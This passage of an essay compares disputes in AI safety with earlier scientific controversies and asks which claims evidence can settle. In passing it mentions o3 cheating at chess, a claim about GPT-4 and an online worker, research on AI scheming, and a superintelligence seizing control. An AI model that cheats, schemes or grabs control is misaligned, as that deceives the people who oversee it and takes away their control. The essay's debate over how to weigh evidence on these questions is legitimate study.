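| Global temperature | Recalculate from station records | A small team's work | Anyone with the skill |
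| Depression genes | Compare very large numbers of people | High, but others had already collected the data | Researchers with access to shared data |
| Psychoanalysis | Assign patients at random to treatment or a waiting list | Years of work, and some patients go untreated | Mainly the clinics that provided it |
| Safety of the financial system | Wait for a severe shock | A global recession | Nobody |

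Practical tests settled disputes fairly quickly when the people running them were ready to accept either answer. The financial case was hardest to settle because calm years looked like success. There were partial tests. In 2009, for example, IMF staff applied a new method to data from 2006, and it flagged the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risk, but they had designed the method after learning what went wrong.

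Different claims in AI safety belong in different rows. Claims about how today's models behave resemble the chimpanzee dispute, because researchers can add comparisons and count results. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do resemble the genetic dispute, because enough data to settle them will eventually arrive, whichever side is right. The claim that a superintelligent system would seize control resembles the financial dispute. Years without a takeover would reassure skeptics but not worried researchers, and both reactions could be reasonable.

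If AI safety's critics are right, its internal disputes may resemble the arguments over the serotonin gene. Geneticists compared variants to explain an effect that was far smaller than they all assumed, and researchers comparing sudden and gradual takeoffs would be making a similar mistake. The warning sign would be results that shrink as methods improve. The claim about GPT-4 and the online worker has weakened in this way, but the finding that o3 cheated at chess has not.

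If the field is right, it may resemble climate science, and independent checks by doubters will keep giving roughly the same answer. Or AI safety may be better seen as the outside critic, and the AI industry as the comfortable profession. Rajan warned of a rare disaster that experts thought unlikely, and he had the same training as the people he failed to convince. Safety researchers can compare themselves to him, but so can any group that has predicted a catastrophe, including those whose catastrophe never came.

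The harm that a mistake could do is not evidence of which comparison fits. Summerfield and colleagues considered the argument that scheming would be so dangerous that people should accept weak evidence for it. They answered that researchers should judge evidence the same way whatever is at stake, because otherwise they will mislead themselves and lose credibility. A government can still act early by requiring precautions against a danger that it thinks has a 5% chance of being real, as long as nobody exaggerates that probability.

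A test that doubters help design and run, as Muller did for temperature, would do most to settle the behavioural claims. Summerfield and colleagues suggest adversarial collaborations, and say that researchers who study scheming already have high standards for sharing code and data. Access to the most advanced systems is harder to get. Transformer reports that training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and David Krueger told the publication that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models. Muller needed only weather records, but a skeptic who wanted to check how a leading company's unreleased systems behave would need that company's permission. Even the METR researchers who had access inside Anthropic could not publish all their evidence.
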